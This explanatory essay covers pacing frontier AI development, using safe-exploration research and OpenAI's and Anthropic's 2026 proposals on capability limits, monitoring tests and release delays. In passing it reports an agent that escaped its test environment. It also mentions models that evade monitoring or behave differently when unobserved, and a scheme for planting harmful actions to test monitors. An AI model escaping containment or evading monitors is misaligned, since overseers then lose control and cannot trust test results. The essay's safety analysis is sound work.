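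They tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The method came close to the best possible reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks.

They then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tires. The car made 60 decisions a second, each based on 45 numbers. It improved on a policy learned from recordings of earlier drives and stayed within the limit. The version that relied on an average estimate had worse collisions. These results are encouraging for a fast physical machine, but they come from three training runs. The safety theorem also doesn't apply to the car, because it used neural networks in place of Gaussian processes.

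The ceiling remains because Vignola and colleagues guarantee only a policy that is nearly optimal among those the system can reach from its starting policies by a continuous series of safe changes. They point out that the safety margin affects which policies the system can reach this way. In the dial example, the lowest score in the gap is 1.5, so lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.2 would let the physician cross to the better settings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a score of 1.5 is.

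### From dial settings to AI models

AI developers follow a looser version of this procedure when they give a new model to their own staff first, then to selected outside users, and finally to the public. Each stage produces evidence about the next. The case for going slowly is strongest for agents that act in the world and weakest where someone can check each result completely, as with machine-checked proofs.

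To apply SafeOpt's rule, developers would need a safety score for the current model, a measure of how different the next model is, and a limit on how much safety can change across a difference of that size. Nobody has a reliable figure for that limit. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

A model's abilities can change abruptly even when the underlying skills improve smoothly. In the 50-step tasks discussed earlier, raising reliability at each step from 90 to 99 percent turns near-certain failure into frequent success. If the task is a cyberattack, developers who test only for complete attacks could see almost nothing in one model and a serious threat in its successor. Testing the individual steps would give earlier warning, provided the developers know which steps matter.

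Safety is also harder to measure than a patient's response. The physician gets a score from every trial, and a setting just below the threshold is only slightly bad. An AI model's worst failures may be rare, and milder ones may not come first. Some releases also can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model after publishing the weights.

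Unlike the physician, who can't change how the patient responds to each setting, AI developers can use safety research to make a model of a given ability safer. Raising every score on the dial by 0.8 would close the gap just as lowering the threshold does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down mainly to give work on preventing risks time to keep up with capabilities.

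### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits, which would rise in stages, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

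OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. For each token in a text, take the probability p that the model gave it. Then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08 nats and a perplexity of 8, and lower is better for both.

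Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure a week earlier and published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it. Mowshowitz also quotes a commenter from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, who was unsure about perplexity but thought it much better than measuring computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

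Developers can use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and test, but they need a separate measure to decide whether to continue, because perplexity measures how far the model's behavior has widened and not the results of widening it. OpenAI's condition about monitoring could serve as that measure if someone made it precise.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

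First, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

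This is a serious problem for staged expansion because SafeOpt works only if nearby options have similar scores. If models with nearly identical loss can differ by 22 points in capability, a small change in loss may greatly change what the model can do, and safe behavior at one point is weak evidence that nearby points are safe.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning fits the experiments on overoptimization,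 in which more training against an imperfect score eventually made behavior worse.

Loss can still be one measure among several. Kaplan proposes tracking it together with the model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions cover most of what loss misses. The ability to evade monitoring is the most directly relevant, because it affects whether overseers can trust the other results.

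### What would permit the next stage

Anthropic has set conditions at several points in a model's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after each new frontier model is ready before using it for capabilities research.

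A new model can help build its successor as soon as it is finished, so a flaw in one model could affect the next before anyone notices. The 14-day wait gives evaluators time to look for flaws first. Because the wait doesn't require the model to pass a test, it protects only if evaluators can find serious problems in two weeks and the company acts on what they find. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan sees the additional measures as a complement to Amodei's proposal for the period after training.

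The evidence could come from a test with a passing mark. Suppose the next stage requires that monitors miss fewer than 1 percent of an agent's harmful actions. Testers could plant 300 harmful actions in the agent's records. If the monitors catch them all, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the monitors meet the requirement, at least for the kinds of action the testers thought to plant.

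Testing for rare failures takes much longer. If an agent completes 100,000 varied test tasks during the 14 days with no serious failure, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 3 in 100,000. But if the company gives it 10 million tasks, it could still have up to 300 serious failures at that rate. All such tests are reliable only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is observing it.

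Nobody has settled who would judge this evidence. The physician's threshold is fixed before the first trial, but an AI company can revise its own when a promising model falls short. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't give a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That criticism is fair to the current proposal, but a monitoring requirement with a fixed passing mark would be a real limit.

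Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further on checking, with a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations to verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and would also track how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI self-improvement among the principles Amodei wants in legislation. If evaluators discover that a company has ignored its own threshold, only an outside authority could make it stop.

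### What delay costs

A company that waits alone may lose ground to its competitors. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its strongest models after an agent escaped from its test environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A 14-day wait is a shorter delay, but it recurs with every new model.

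Delays also harm people who would have benefited from the model. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay of weeks to a system that speeds up medical research could likewise mean that someone else dies before a cure is found, though nobody can say who.

The benefit of a short delay may be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. They think this probably requires an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable and believes AI can be built safely. Much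 of the disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make highly capable systems safe.
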